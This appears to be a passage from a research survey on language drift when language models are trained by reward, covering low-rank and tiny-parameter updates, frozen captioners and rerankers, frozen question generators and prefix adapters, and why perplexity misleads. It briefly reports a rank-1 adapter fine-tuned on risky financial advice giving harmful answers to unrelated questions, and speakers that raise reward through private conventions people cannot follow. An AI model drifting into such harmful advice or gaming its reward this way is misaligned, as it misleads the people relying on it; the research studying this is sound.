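Developers often leave the embeddings and the output matrix untouched. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices, and *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used LoRA of rank 32 with frozen embedding layers and no trainable biases. If the output matrix is fixed, its weights for "spoon" don't change, so training can make the model write "spoon" instead of "kite" only by changing the vector that leaves the last layer.

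So there are decent reasons to expect less drift, on average, when only a small part of the model is trained. But training a small part doesn't change which outputs earn a high reward. He et al. show that early in training, a LoRA update is roughly the gradient for the full weight matrix, compressed through one of LoRA's two thin matrices and then expanded again. If "dog dog dog" earns a high reward, the low-rank update still moves the model towards producing it, as far as the available directions allow.

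### What one parameter can do

The simplest possible update is a single trainable number $b$ that the model adds to the logit of one token at every position. If the token had probability $p$, its new probability is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{b}}{1 - p + p\,e^{b}}$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.001, so that the model would write the token about once in a thousand positions. The last column gives the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one, per token and in natural logarithms:

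| Added to the logit | New probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 2.9 |
| 12 | 0.994 | 6.8 |

In the last row, the model repeats the token almost without end, with a different token only about once in 164 positions. Every other parameter, including all those that encode English grammar, is exactly as it was. The number of trainable parameters is also the same in every row, and only the size of the update differs. (The base model would not really give the token the same probability everywhere, but an increase of 12 makes it the most likely choice wherever it had more than about 6 chances in a million.)

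A task reward probably wouldn't lead to this result, because in an image game, a speaker that wrote "dog" for every picture would fail whenever the target was something else. Training is more likely to lower the logit of a word that rarely helps the listener. If the base model gives "the" a probability of 0.3, subtracting 5 from its logit reduces that probability to 0.003. Changing one parameter is therefore enough to remove nearly all the definite articles from a model's English, a mild version of what happened to the most common words in Lee and colleagues' game.

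A single bias can't give a word a new meaning, but a rank-1 update to the output matrix can. Call that matrix $W$, and let $w_{\text{kite}}$ and $w_{\text{spoon}}$ be the rows that produce the logits of the two words, treating each word as one token. The updated matrix is

$$W' = W + (e_{\text{kite}} - e_{\text{spoon}})(w_{\text{spoon}} - w_{\text{kite}})^{\top}$$

where $e_{\text{kite}}$ is a column of zeros with a 1 in the row for "kite", and $e_{\text{spoon}}$ likewise. In the row for "kite", the added term cancels $w_{\text{kite}}$ and puts $w_{\text{spoon}}$ in its place, and in the row for "spoon" it does the reverse. Whenever the base model would have written "kite" next, the new model writes "spoon" with the same probability. The result is semantic drift with the grammar intact. Rank 8 has room for eight such swaps.

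Freezing the output matrix rules out this exact update. But a rank-1 update to the last feed-forward part could approximate it if $A$ responded to the vectors that usually lead to "kite" and $B$ raised the logit of "spoon" while lowering that of "kite". Whether reward training would find such an update presumably depends on whether the listener is fixed or also learning.

The examples also show why it matters where an update is made. One number added just before the softmax affects every token the model writes, while the same number added deep inside one layer might have almost no effect.

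### Large changes from very small updates

The smallest updates that researchers have trained on a real task are in work on mathematical reasoning. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced TinyLoRA, which changes a weight matrix $W$ as follows:

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_iP_i\right)V^{\top}$$

$U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the singular value decomposition of $W$ and describe the directions in which the matrix acts most strongly. The $P_i$ are fixed random matrices, and only the numbers $v_i$ are trainable. All the matrices in the model can share the same $v_i$, so the whole model can have as few as one trainable parameter.

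The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, with a reward for matching the correct answer and no KL penalty. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91% with 13 trainable parameters and to 95% with 120. Training a single parameter added about 4 points. When the same model was trained to imitate worked solutions instead, it reached 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120.

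Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to how much information each kind of training supplies. A right-or-wrong reward gives at most one bit per sampled answer. A worked solution contains far more, and nothing in it marks which details matter, so the model has to store them all. If this is right, small updates are a less promising remedy for drift, because a tight limit on parameters would restrict imitation of human text much more than learning from a reward. The team also found that larger models need fewer trainable parameters to get within 5% of their best score, so a fixed number of parameters would restrain a large model less than a small one.

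In a second set-up, with harder training problems and a small KL penalty, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training and 91.8% with 13 trained parameters. A good part of the 15-point gain in the first set-up may therefore reflect how that set-up posed or graded the questions. Still, the model's average over six mathematics tests in the second set-up rose from 40.3 to 50.1 with 13 parameters, about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, which reached 55.2. Llama models improved less, and barely at all with fewer than five parameters. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining, and they tested only mathematics.

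They also suggest that the knowledge was already in the model and that training only had to change its style, for instance by making its answers longer. In their experiments, larger updates tended to produce longer answers. They report accuracy, reward and length but no measure of fluency, so their results aren't evidence of drift. But if training a handful of parameters can change a model's style enough to raise its scores this much, it can presumably also make the style worse.

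Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained a rank-1 LoRA on every attention and feed-forward matrix of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They used supervised training on 1,000 reasoning examples from DeepSeek R1. The LoRA had less than 0.03% as many parameters as the base model but recovered 73% to 90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning. On one set of competition problems, the base model solved 23%, the LoRA version 50% and the fully fine-tuned version 60%.

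The location of the updates mattered here too. Removing the updates to the attention matrices lowered the model's scores, but they stayed above the base model's. Removing the updates to the feed-forward matrices lowered the scores much more, to below the base model's on one of three tests. Ward and colleagues also tried amplifying individual directions that LoRA had learned. They saw no effect until they exceeded 50 times the normal strength, when the model became prone to writing "Wait", as reasoning models often do when they start to reconsider. They call this anecdotal and their steering results inconclusive, but it resembles the one-parameter example, in which the same direction is harmless at one strength and dominates the text at another.

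Small updates can also change what a model recommends. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, using a single rank-1 LoRA adapter. They asked it eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and had another language model grade the answers. The share of harmful answers jumped soon after training began, reproducing earlier reports that narrow training of this kind has broad effects.

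This result has limited direct relevance to language drift, because an answer counted as harmful only if the grader also found it reasonably coherent. It shows that a rank-1 update can affect behaviour well outside its training data, but it is weak evidence about whether the English suffers. The effect was also less robust than earlier work implied. About 40 examples of good advice seemed to correct the model and protect it against a second round of bad advice, but the good answers in the data were much longer than the bad ones. After the team matched the lengths, the model became susceptible again.

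The training settings in that study also show that rank can be a misleading measure of size. Rao and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 256 for the rank-1 adapter and to 64 for a comparison at rank 32. The usual rule multiplies an adapter's output by $\alpha/r$, where $r$ is the rank, which gives 256 for the smaller adapter and 2 for the larger one. The learning rate has a similar influence. In more than 3,000 experiments, He and colleagues found LoRA more sensitive to it than to the other settings they varied.

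### Limits on weights and limits on outputs

Freezing most of a model restricts which weights can change, or in which directions. It restricts the model's outputs, and therefore language drift, only indirectly. As the one-parameter example shows, changing a single parameter can change the output almost completely. It is also possible to change millions of weights without changing any output probability. For example, each feed-forward part contains thousands of units whose order is arbitrary, so shuffling them along with their connections has no effect on the output.

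If no logit changes by more than $\delta$ at any position, the log-probability of any token is guaranteed to change by at most $2\delta$. With $\delta$ = 0.1, a ten-token message can become at most $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, times more or less likely. This holds whether the developer trained 13 parameters or all of them, but the number of trained parameters alone gives no such bound. In practice, developers who want to limit how much outputs change usually add a KL penalty. For the repeating model in the table, the penalty would be 6.8 per token, however few parameters had changed.

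Limiting training to a small set of weights guarantees that the change is reversible. As Hu and colleagues point out, subtracting $BA$ from the adapted matrix recovers $W_0$, and deleting a prefix or an adapter also restores the base model, provided the developer kept the original values of anything else that training changed. A developer who notices that a speaker's English has deteriorated can therefore always restore the original English, but doing so removes what the speaker learned from the reward.

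## Speakers whose language model is frozen

Developers can stop a reward from changing how a model writes by freezing the part that produces the words and training something else. For the referential game, Lazaridou and colleagues describe this as learning "what" to say from the reward and "how" to say it from ordinary text. Older text-generation systems similarly separated planning the content from wording it.

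Two studies from 2020 compared speakers whose language model was frozen with speakers whose wording the reward could change. The frozen speakers kept most of their English in both studies, but it is harder to tell how much of that was due to freezing.

### Choosing among 20 captions

The English-speaking models in Lazaridou's game all start from the same kind of captioner. An image network converts the target picture into numbers, and a small recurrent network generates a caption of up to 25 words from a vocabulary of 2,685. The captioner is trained on human captions and never receives the distractor as input.

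The team then added the reward in three ways. In reward fine-tuning, REINFORCE updates the captioner's parameters, with or without a KL penalty. In multi-task training, the captioner learns from the reward and from human captions at the same time, with a weight of 0.1 or 1 on the captions. In reranking, the captioner is frozen. It samples 20 captions of the target, and a small extra network that sees both pictures learns by REINFORCE which caption to send.

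The team tried two kinds of reranker. The noisy-channel version chooses caption $s$ with probability

$$\pi(s) \propto p(t \mid s, u)\; p(s \mid u_t)$$

Here $u$ is the pair of pictures, $t$ indicates which one is the target, and $u_t$ is the target picture. The first factor is the speaker's estimate of how likely a listener is to pick the target after reading the caption. The second is the frozen captioner's probability for the caption.

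In the earlier example, the target shows the kite beside a tree and the distractor shows it beside a pond. If there are only two candidate captions, the captioner might give "a girl is flying a kite" a probability of 0.6 and "a girl is standing by a tree" 0.4. The first caption fits both pictures, so the estimated chance that the listener picks the target is 0.5. For the second, it is 0.95. Multiplying each caption's probability by this chance gives 0.30 and 0.38, so the reranker sends the tree caption 56% of the time, although the captioner gives the kite caption a higher probability.

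The other version, a product of experts, replaces the first factor with a trained score for the caption given both pictures together. It also raises the captioner's probability to a power of 0 or 1. When the power is 0, the captioner affects the choice only by supplying the candidates.

Similar speakers had worked earlier without reward training. Andreas and Klein (2016), in *Reasoning About Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers*, placed a basic speaker inside a model that reasons about how a listener will respond. They trained it only on ordinary captions. People playing a similar game with this speaker succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 69% for existing techniques. Lazaridou's noisy-channel speaker differs mainly in learning its model of the listener from the reward.

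### Results with people

Each speaker in the table below trained with a joint listener. The team then collected 400 human judgements per speaker on the difficult pairs of pictures. The last two columns show the log-probability of the whole message and the share of 3-grams found in human captions of the target.

| Speaker | Success with joint listener | Success with people | Log-probability | Shared 3-grams |
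|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioner, likeliest word at each step | 0.77 | 0.78 | −8.63 | 0.30 |
| Captioner, likeliest of 20 samples | 0.78 | 0.77 | −8.71 | 0.37 |
| Reward fine-tuning, no KL penalty | 0.82 | 0.62 | −442.00 | 0.00 |
| Reward fine-tuning, KL penalty | 0.79 | 0.69 | −11.75 | 0.22 |
| Multi-task, caption weight 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.71 | −18.08 | 0.18 |
| Multi-task, caption weight 1 | 0.90 | 0.69 | −10.68 | 0.18 |
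| Product-of-experts reranker, power 0 | 0.92 | 0.81 | −10.18 | 0.24 |
| Product-of-experts reranker, power 1 | 0.91 | 0.78 | −8.95 | 0.30 |
| Noisy-channel reranker | 0.83 | 0.86 | −10.02 | 0.30 |

Whenever reward training could change the captioner, it did worse with people than the original captioner. Fine-tuning without a KL penalty gained 5 points with the joint listener but lost about 16 with people. Adding the penalty recovered 7 of the points lost with people. Multi-task training gained up to 17 points with the joint listener but still lost at least 6 with people.

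The rerankers avoided this loss, but the evidence that they improved on the captioner is weaker. With 400 judgements, each human score has a standard error of about 2 points, and only the noisy-channel reranker did significantly better than the captioner that picks the most likely word at each step.

Fluency only partly explains how often people succeeded with a speaker's messages. The multi-task speaker with a caption weight of 1 wrote messages about as probable as the noisy-channel reranker's, yet people succeeded with 69% of its messages and 86% of the reranker's. Increasing that weight from 0.1 to 1 made the messages far more fluent, but people did no better with them. It also reduced the share of the messages' content words that appeared in the human captions from 78% to 63%. Lazaridou and colleagues write that all their language safeguards limited both structural and semantic drift.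 For the multi-task speaker, the log-probabilities support this claim, but the word overlap doesn't.

Freezing the captioner didn't prevent drift entirely either. The product-of-experts reranker with a power of 0 did 11 points better with the joint listener than with people. One sample message was "the tent is in the tree", where "tree" meant the ground. A captioner makes mistakes, and if the listener has learned to act on one of them, the reranker can learn to pick captions that contain it.

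The noisy-channel reranker used the same frozen captioner but showed no such gap, plausibly because it must match the caption against each picture separately, which is closer to what a person does. The product of experts merges the two pictures before scoring, so it can more easily learn arbitrary associations. If that is right, the gap depended on the form of the trained part as well as on freezing the captioner.

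### Which measures predicted human success

The team also tested, separately for each of the nine speakers in the table, which automatic measures predicted whether people understood a message. Overlap in single words was a significant predictor for six speakers and overlap in 3-grams for five. The log-probability of the text alone was significant for three, and the log-probability given the image for none. None of the four measures was significant for the noisy-channel reranker, the speaker people understood best.

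This complicates monitoring drift, because the two better measures require human descriptions of the same picture. A test on 400 judgements can miss a weak relationship, and if nearly all of a speaker's messages are bad, as they are without the KL penalty, there is little variation in quality to predict.

Lazaridou and colleagues ran a more useful check by testing the messages on a fixed listener that hadn't trained with the speaker. This listener had learned from human captions chosen to distinguish the two pictures. Its success rate was 0.63 with the speaker fine-tuned without a KL penalty, compared with 0.62 for people, and 0.84 with the noisy-channel reranker, compared with 0.86 for people. Across the speakers, its success rate significantly predicted human success.

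### Why reranking is a special case

These results are often the best reason to expect that freezing a language model protects its English. But a reranker and a fine-tuned captioner differ in more than whether the language model is frozen. The reranker receives the distractor as input, while the fine-tuned captioner receives only the target and can at best learn which details help on average. Reward fine-tuning also updates the image network, which the rerankers keep frozen.

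More importantly, a reranker can only send complete sentences that the frozen captioner has just written. If the captioner samples a message $m$ with probability $p(m)$, the chance that $m$ appears among 20 samples is at most $20\,p(m)$, so the speaker's probability of sending it satisfies

$$\pi(m) \le 20\,p(m)$$

The KL divergence of the speaker from the captioner's sampling distribution is therefore at most $\log 20$, or about 3.0 nats, for a whole message. This bound holds regardless of the reranker's size or training time. A broken sentence that the captioner produces once in a million attempts can make up at most one in 50,000 of the speaker's messages.

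An adapter inside the captioner has no such limit, because it changes the probability of each word. None of the speakers in this study had a partly frozen captioner. The comparison is therefore good evidence for selecting among a frozen model's outputs, but much weaker evidence for training a small part of the model.

The limit also has a drawback, because a reranker can't send a useful message that the captioner never proposes. When the team replaced the captioner's samples with human captions of the target, human success rose from 0.81 to 0.93 for the product of experts and from 0.86 to 0.88 for the noisy channel. Lazaridou and colleagues expect reranking to work poorly with a general language model such as GPT-2, whose samples may have little to do with the task.

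### Drift without a single unnatural sentence

Using human captions as candidates also removes the possibility of bad English. Every message is then something a person wrote about the target, so any remaining drift must be pragmatic. The team used this set-up to test what happens when the joint reward changes more of the system:

| Parts trained on the joint reward | Success with joint listener | Success with people | Difference |
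|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker | 0.88 | 0.92 | −0.04 |
| Reranker and speaker's image network | 0.92 | 0.90 | +0.02 |
| Reranker and both agents' image networks | 0.96 | 0.88 | +0.08 |

In one test round, the speaker sent "Mike has a hat". Mike wore a hat in both pictures, so a person could only guess, but the joint listener picked the target. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the pair had come to use the sentence to mean something else, perhaps that the hat was yellow or that the picture was slightly darker. The agents can respond to such details because their image networks are trainable, even though neither agent can change the wording.

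The series is one of the few direct tests of whether training more of a system increases drift, and drift did increase, as expected. But the series has only three steps, and two thirds of the increase comes from greater success with the joint listener. Human success fell by 4 points, which is a little under two standard errors if each figure is based on 400 judgements, as in the main comparison. The last step also changes the listener, so besides adding trained parameters, it gives the speaker and listener more room to adapt to each other.

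Freezing the entire language model can protect grammar and the ordinary meanings of words, but the trained part still determines when the speaker uses a sentence, and that seems to be enough for a private convention to form.

The team retrained four of the speakers with rewards from the fixed listener, which was more reliable, and three of them did better with people. Human success rose from 0.69 to 0.75 for reward fine-tuning with a KL penalty, from 0.81 to 0.86 for the product of experts with a power of 0, and from 0.86 to 0.87 for the noisy channel. It fell from 0.71 to 0.68 for multi-task training with a caption weight of 0.1. Even with this reward, neither speaker with a trainable captioner did as well with people as the original captioner. The product of experts scored 0.93 with the fixed listener, 0.07 above its human score, so some of its messages probably still relied on that listener's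 quirks.

### Planning questions for a frozen speaker

A trained planner can direct what a frozen network writes, instead of choosing among finished sentences. Cogswell, Lu and colleagues (2020) tested this design in *Dialog without Dialog Data*, using a guessing game. A questioner sees a pool of two to nine images, one of which is the secret target. It asks an answerer one question per round and then guesses which image the answers describe. The answerer is a standard model for answering questions about images, frozen throughout, which can also reply that a question is not relevant.

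The questioner first learns from single human questions, each with different answers for two similar images, and never sees a human dialogue. In the second stage, its only supervision is which image was the target. A smooth approximation to discrete sampling lets the gradient of the guessing error flow back through the questioner, so the method doesn't use REINFORCE.

The questioner has three parts. The planner combines the images with the earlier questions and answers to produce an intention code representing what to ask next. The speaker, a recurrent network, receives only that code and turns it into a question. The predictor guesses the target from the dialogue so far. After pretraining, Cogswell and colleagues freeze the speaker and train the planner and predictor.

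The code consists of 128 variables with four possible values each. That allows $4^{128} = 2^{256}$ codes, far more than the number of questions anyone would want to ask, so making the code discrete doesn't by itself restrict it much. The pretraining objective does more. An encoder reads a human question $x$ and the images $I$ and produces a distribution $q$ over codes $z$. The speaker then has to reproduce the question from a sampled code. With $N$ variables in the code, the quantity to minimise is

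$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\left[\log p(x \mid z)\right] + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(q(z_n \mid x, I)\,\|\,\text{uniform}\right)$$

The first term rewards accurate reproduction. The second penalizes each variable for departing from an even spread over its four values, which discourages unnecessary detail in the code. Machine-learning researchers call this combination variational training. Unlike the KL penalty on outputs, the second term applies to the code and is used during pretraining.

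The questioner then trains on the game for 20 epochs (passes through the training data), mostly learning to keep track of several rounds of answers while the parts that select what to ask about stay fixed. After that, the whole planner trains for 5 more epochs.

### Automatic and human results

Cogswell and colleagues compare their model with two others. One is the same model after pretraining only. The other, which they call typical transfer, is a conventional version whose speaker continues to train. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses, followed by the perplexity of the questions under a language model of human questions:

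| Game | Pretraining only | Typical transfer | Frozen speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 similar photographs, 1 round | 73%, 2.6 | 71%, 10.6 | 82%, 2.6 |
| 2 random photographs, 5 rounds | 64%, 2.6 | 86%, 17.0 | 95%, 2.7 |
| 9 random photographs, 9 rounds | 18%, 2.7 | 78%, 40.7 | 53%, 2.6 |
| 9 animal pictures, 9 rounds | 47%, 2.5 | 48%, 12.6 | 74%, 2.4 |
| 9 bird pictures, 9 rounds | 36%, 2.6 | 38%, 20.9 | 74%, 2.5 |

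The frozen speaker's questions stayed close to the human ones throughout, while the conventional model drifted into questions like "sweetest meters what is the color?". The frozen speaker also usually won the game more often. The exception was the pool of nine ordinary photographs, where the conventional model was ahead by 25 points, so keeping the questions natural may hurt performance when the task requires more of them. The frozen speaker's questions were also somewhat repetitive, which their low perplexity does not show. By the paper's measure of variety, it produced almost the same few questions over and over for the bird pictures.

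The conventional questioner drifted even though the answerer never changed. A fixed partner limits drift less here than in the referential game, because the questioner also interprets the replies. If a nonsensical question elicits "white" for one image and "2" for another, the predictor can learn to use that difference. Training can therefore produce a private code shared by the planner, speaker and predictor, with the answerer serving only as a source of signals.

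Human judges broadly agreed with the automatic scores. They compared questions about 300 pools of four images, chosen because all three models had guessed correctly on them. The judges found the frozen speaker's question more understandable than the conventional model's in 49.4% of comparisons and less understandable in 17.9%, with the rest tied. They found it more relevant to the images in 47.8% and less relevant in 30.2%. The frozen speaker and the model with pretraining only did about equally well on both measures.

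When people took over as answerers, the frozen-speaker model guessed the target 69% of the time after four answers, compared with 45% for the conventional model, 23% for the pretrained one and 25% expected from random guessing. The study may have been small, because the published percentages match 34 of 49 games, 22 of 49 and 11 of 48, though larger multiples of those numbers would also fit. With about 49 games per model, the frozen-speaker model's lead over the conventional one would be about two and a half standard errors.

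### What freezing the speaker contributed

The conventional model differs from the proposed one in three respects. Its speaker is trainable, its code is continuous instead of discrete, and its pretraining has no variational term. The large gap in perplexity therefore can't be credited to freezing alone. The supplement includes further versions that make it possible to separate these changes, with scores averaged over ten game settings:

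| Code | Variational pretraining | Speaker during task training | Correct guesses | Perplexity | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete | Yes | Frozen | 80% | 2.53 | 0.85 |
| Discrete | Yes | Trained | 82% | 2.54 | 0.85 |
| Continuous | Yes | Frozen | 75% | 2.45 | 0.66 |
| Continuous | No | Frozen | 78% | 4.27 | 0.83 |

Relevance here is the answerer's estimate that a question applies to at least one image in the pool. The top two versions both trained on the game in one step instead of two. They differ only in whether the speaker was frozen, and their scores are nearly identical. Cogswell and colleagues found the unfrozen speaker's questions "somewhat less understandable" on inspection, but they say that freezing played a minor role and that variational pretraining mattered most.

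The bottom version is stronger evidence against the idea that a frozen speaker must keep writing well. Its speaker was also frozen, yet its perplexity was much higher than with variational pretraining, which Cogswell and colleagues take as a sign of language drift. Its relevance score was better, however, so the measures don't entirely agree. A frozen speaker learned to write from the codes it received in pretraining. If the planner later produces very different codes, the speaker is given inputs unlike those it was trained on, as a language model is when it receives a trained prefix that matches no real words. A reviewer raised this possibility in the published NeurIPS reviews of *Dialog without Dialog Data* (2020). Variational pretraining may help by exposing the speaker to a wide range of codes, so that most codes the planner might send already lead to a sensible question.

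Freezing could still matter a good deal when the other safeguards are absent, but add little when the code already gives the speaker familiar inputs. The conventional model, with a continuous code, no variational pretraining and a trained speaker, had perplexities from 10.6 to 40.7 in the main results. The bottom version in this table also has a continuous code and no variational pretraining, but its speaker is frozen, and its perplexity was 4.27. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two sets of results average over different games and the training schedules may have differed.

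The speaker also had little to gain from changing its questions. In another test, the team trained a copy of the questioner on the task but made it ask exactly what a copy without task training would have asked. It reached 78%, compared with 72% before task training and 81% for the full model, so about two thirds of the improvement came from better use of the answers. Similarly, in the translation games, training only the listener produced more than half of the gain. A task that depended more on asking new kinds of questions would be a harder test.

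The reviewers also noticed a missing comparison. A common way to limit drift is to keep training on human text alongside the task, as Lewis and colleagues did with their negotiators, and one reviewer asked for a conventional model trained this way. Without it, the experiment can't show that a frozen speaker is better than a trainable one that is still trained on human questions. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer, who summarised the reviews, considered this design alongside Lazaridou's rerankers and the methods of Lee and Lu, and wrote that nobody knew whether any of them was superior.

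### Models that only read

Reward training can also damage a language model that generates no text. In a text-based game, an agent reads a description of its surroundings and chooses from a list of permitted actions, so its language model only represents the text. In *On the Effects of Fine-tuning Language Models for Text-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Gruppi, Dan and colleagues (2025) compared agents whose language model stayed fixed with agents that fine-tuned it on the game. They found that unsuitable fine-tuning shifted how the model represented word meanings, which they call semantic degeneration, and that this affected the agents' performance on tasks similar in meaning to the training games.

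Strictly, this is forgetting rather than language drift, since the agent produces no text that could become unnatural. But it qualifies the result from the translation game, where the listener still understood real English. That listener learned from correct answers, whereas an agent in a text game learns from reward, which does nothing to preserve distinctions between words when those distinctions don't affect its score.

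## An adapter trained by reward in an image-guessing game

The frozen speakers in the two 2020 studies were small recurrent networks trained on captions or questions. In *Know your audience*, Singh, Ding and colleagues (2023) instead froze a pretrained language model with 1.4 billion parameters and used a reward to train an adapter containing less than 0.1% of the speaker's parameters. They write that training more than the adapter increased language drift, but they report results only for speakers in which this adapter alone was trained.

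### One trained layer between two frozen models

The speaker has three parts. The first is the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained on images and accompanying text from the web. It turns a picture into 256 vectors of 768 numbers, one for each cell of a 16 by 16 grid. The last part is the language model, which writes a caption of up to 32 tokens. Both stay frozen. The adapter between them is a single attention layer:

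$$A(x) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V, \qquad K = E(x)W_K, \quad V = E(x)W_V$$

$E(x)$ is the 256 × 768 matrix of image vectors for picture $x$, and $Q$ holds 32 learned queries of $d$ = 32 numbers each. For each query, the layer takes a softmax-weighted average of the 256 rows of $V$. The result is 32 vectors of 2,048 numbers each, the size of the language model's token embeddings. The language model processes them like 32 tokens at the start of its text.

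Training can change only $Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$:

| Matrix | Size | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| $W_V$ | 768 × 2,048 | 1,572,864 |
| $W_K$ | 768 × 32 | 24,576 |
| $Q$ | 32 × 32 | 1,024 |
| Total | | 1,598,464 |

That is about 0.09% of the speaker's 1.7 billion parameters, and 98% of it is in $W_V$.

The adapter therefore produces a prefix that depends on the picture. This prefix is more restricted than those of Li and Liang because it enters the language model only at the input, while theirs supplied vectors to every layer. Each of its vectors is also a combination of the 768 rows of $W_V$, so for any given $W_V$ the prefix vectors can span at most 768 of the 2,048 dimensions. Singh and colleagues took part of the design from *ClipCap* (2021), a captioner that also turns CLIP's output into a prefix. *ClipCap* has one version that trains the language model and one that freezes it, and the frozen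 version did better in some supervised experiments.

Before reward training, Singh and colleagues trained the adapter for 500,000 steps on Conceptual Captions, a set of web images with their accompanying text. All the reward runs start from this captioner. Reward training can't change the language model's knowledge of English, but it can overwrite what the speaker learned about describing pictures, because that is stored in the adapter.

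### Informing one listener but not the other

The game comes from Dixit, a board game in which a player describes a card and scores if some of the other players, but not all, can find it. Here, two listeners each have to pick the target from four pictures. Both are frozen copies of ALIGN, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, and they pick the picture with the highest score. The only difference is that the first listener gets the original pictures, while the second gets them cropped to the top-right quarter, heavily blurred, or in grayscale.

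For a message $m$, the reward is

$$r = a_1 - a_2 - \lambda\,|m|$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are 1 if the respective listener picks the target and 0 if not, and $|m|$ is the number of words. Apart from the length penalty, the speaker earns 1 if only the first listener succeeds, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise. REINFORCE then updates the adapter.

Singh and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.003 for pictures of clothing and 0.0003 for ordinary photographs, so the penalty for a ten-word caption is 0.03 or 0.003, respectively. They found it crucial to tune this weight so that the penalty didn't dominate the reward early on. On the photographs, for example, the original captioner gave the first listener an average advantage of only 0.003, and the larger weight would have penalized even a six-word caption by 0.018.

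### What the speaker learned to mention

The clothing pictures come from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grayscale images that the team coloured in one of eight hues. For the cropped listener, each picture contains two items, one at the top right and one at the bottom left. The photographs come from COCO. The percentages below are shares of captions before and after reward training, averaged over five runs:

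| Second listener sees | Example caption before | Example caption after | Change over all captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-right quarter of clothing picture | "a set of shoes and a t-shirt" | "a t-shirt" | Names bottom-left item: 29% to 60%. Names top-right item: 31% to 14% |
| Blurred clothing | "the yellow jacket with a black hood" | "a hooded jacket" | Uses a colour word: 56% to 0.4%. Names the item: 44% to 42% |
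| Grayscale clothing | "the yellow jacket with a black hood" | "yellow" | Uses a colour word: 56% to 100%. Names the item: 44% to 0% |
| Grayscale photograph | "person, a cyclist, is pictured in his new bike" | "a red and white" | Uses a colour word: 3% to 99% |

In each case the speaker, without being given any examples of what to say, found a detail that only the first listener could use. A caption such as "yellow" is the kind that earns the reward, so it isn't drift in itself, although "a red and white" seems to have lost its noun. The reward can also rise without the speaker being helpful. On photographs, both listeners became much less accurate than at the start, and the reward rose because the second listener's accuracy fell more.

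Singh and colleagues compared the trained speaker with the original captioner given a text prompt. The prompt "the color of this image is" produced colour words in 90% of clothing captions, but the gap in accuracy between the listeners was 0.17, compared with 0.42 after training. On photographs, the best prompt they tried produced colour words in 54% of captions. Small changes to a prompt could have large effects. With "color:", the share of clothing captions containing colour words was 30% or 97% depending on whether the prompt ended with a space. The trained prefix changed the frozen model's output more, and more reliably, than any of these prompts, so a language model's output can still change a lot when the model is frozen.

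### The likelihood scores

The team looked for structural drift by scoring captions with Ada, a small GPT-3 model that was not used in the training. The table gives average log-probabilities before and after reward training. The last column, which is not in the paper, estimates caption length by dividing the whole-message scores by the per-token scores.

| Second listener | Whole message | Per token | Reference captions, per token | Estimated tokens |
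|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | −33.33 to −17.41 | −4.16 to −7.14 | −5.82 | 8.0 to 2.4 |
| Blur | −28.64 to −19.01 | −4.13 to −8.38 | −7.67 | 6.9 to 2.3 |
| Grayscale clothing | −28.64 to −9.26 | −4.13 to −4.23 | −7.67 | 6.9 to 2.2 |
| Grayscale photographs | −28.44 to −29.49 | −4.46 to −2.51 | −4.77 | 6.4 to 11.8 |

The English improved in all three clothing settings when scored by whole message. Singh and colleagues call this surprising and attribute it to the length penalty, which shortened the captions. For crop and blur, the English got worse when scored per token. The captions' perplexity rose from about 64 to 1,270 with the cropped listener and from about 62 to 4,370 with the blurred one.

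That may not be a collapse, because the reference captions for blur also have a high perplexity, about 2,130. For the coloured clothing pictures, the team generated the references from the labels, as in "red pullover", and only the photographs have captions written by people. Such phrases have high perplexity partly because they are short. A language model can rarely predict the first token of a text well, because it has no context for it, and in a two-token caption that token makes up half of the average.

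Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, found the same effect in good prose. They used GPT-2 to score 2,786 passages from well-regarded Wikipedia articles. Most passages under 25 tokens had perplexities between 100 and 1,000, and longer passages generally had lower perplexities. In one example, two consecutive sentences about the emperor Nero have perplexities of 77 and 188 separately but 61 together.

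The drop in the per-token scores could come from worse English, shorter captions or both. The fairest available comparison is from training with the blurred listener, because the captions and references were similar in length. The speaker's captions averaged about 2.3 tokens and the references 2.0, and the speaker's tokens were about half as probable as those in the references. This fits the samples, in which Singh and colleagues noticed "moderate language degradation in some cases". With the cropped listener, the trained captions were less than half as long as the references, so the scores are weak evidence about grammar.

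### How repetition raises the score

On photographs, the per-token score rose a lot, to well above that of the human captions, but the English had not improved. Singh and colleagues traced the rise to one of the five runs, in which the speaker had begun to write long captions that repeated themselves.

Suppose, for example, that a caption has three tokens, each with a log-probability of −5. Its whole-message score is −15 and its per-token score is −5. The speaker then repeats the caption three more times. The repeated tokens are easy to predict, so the scoring model gives each one −0.5. The whole-message score falls to −19.5, which reflects that the caption is now worse, but the per-token score rises to about −1.6.

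Wang and colleagues tested this by repeating the last ten tokens of each of their Wikipedia passages twelve times. Average perplexity fell from 412 to 4.8, and no passage scored worse. Some of the improvement would come from the added length, but a measure of fluency should still penalise text that has become nonsense.

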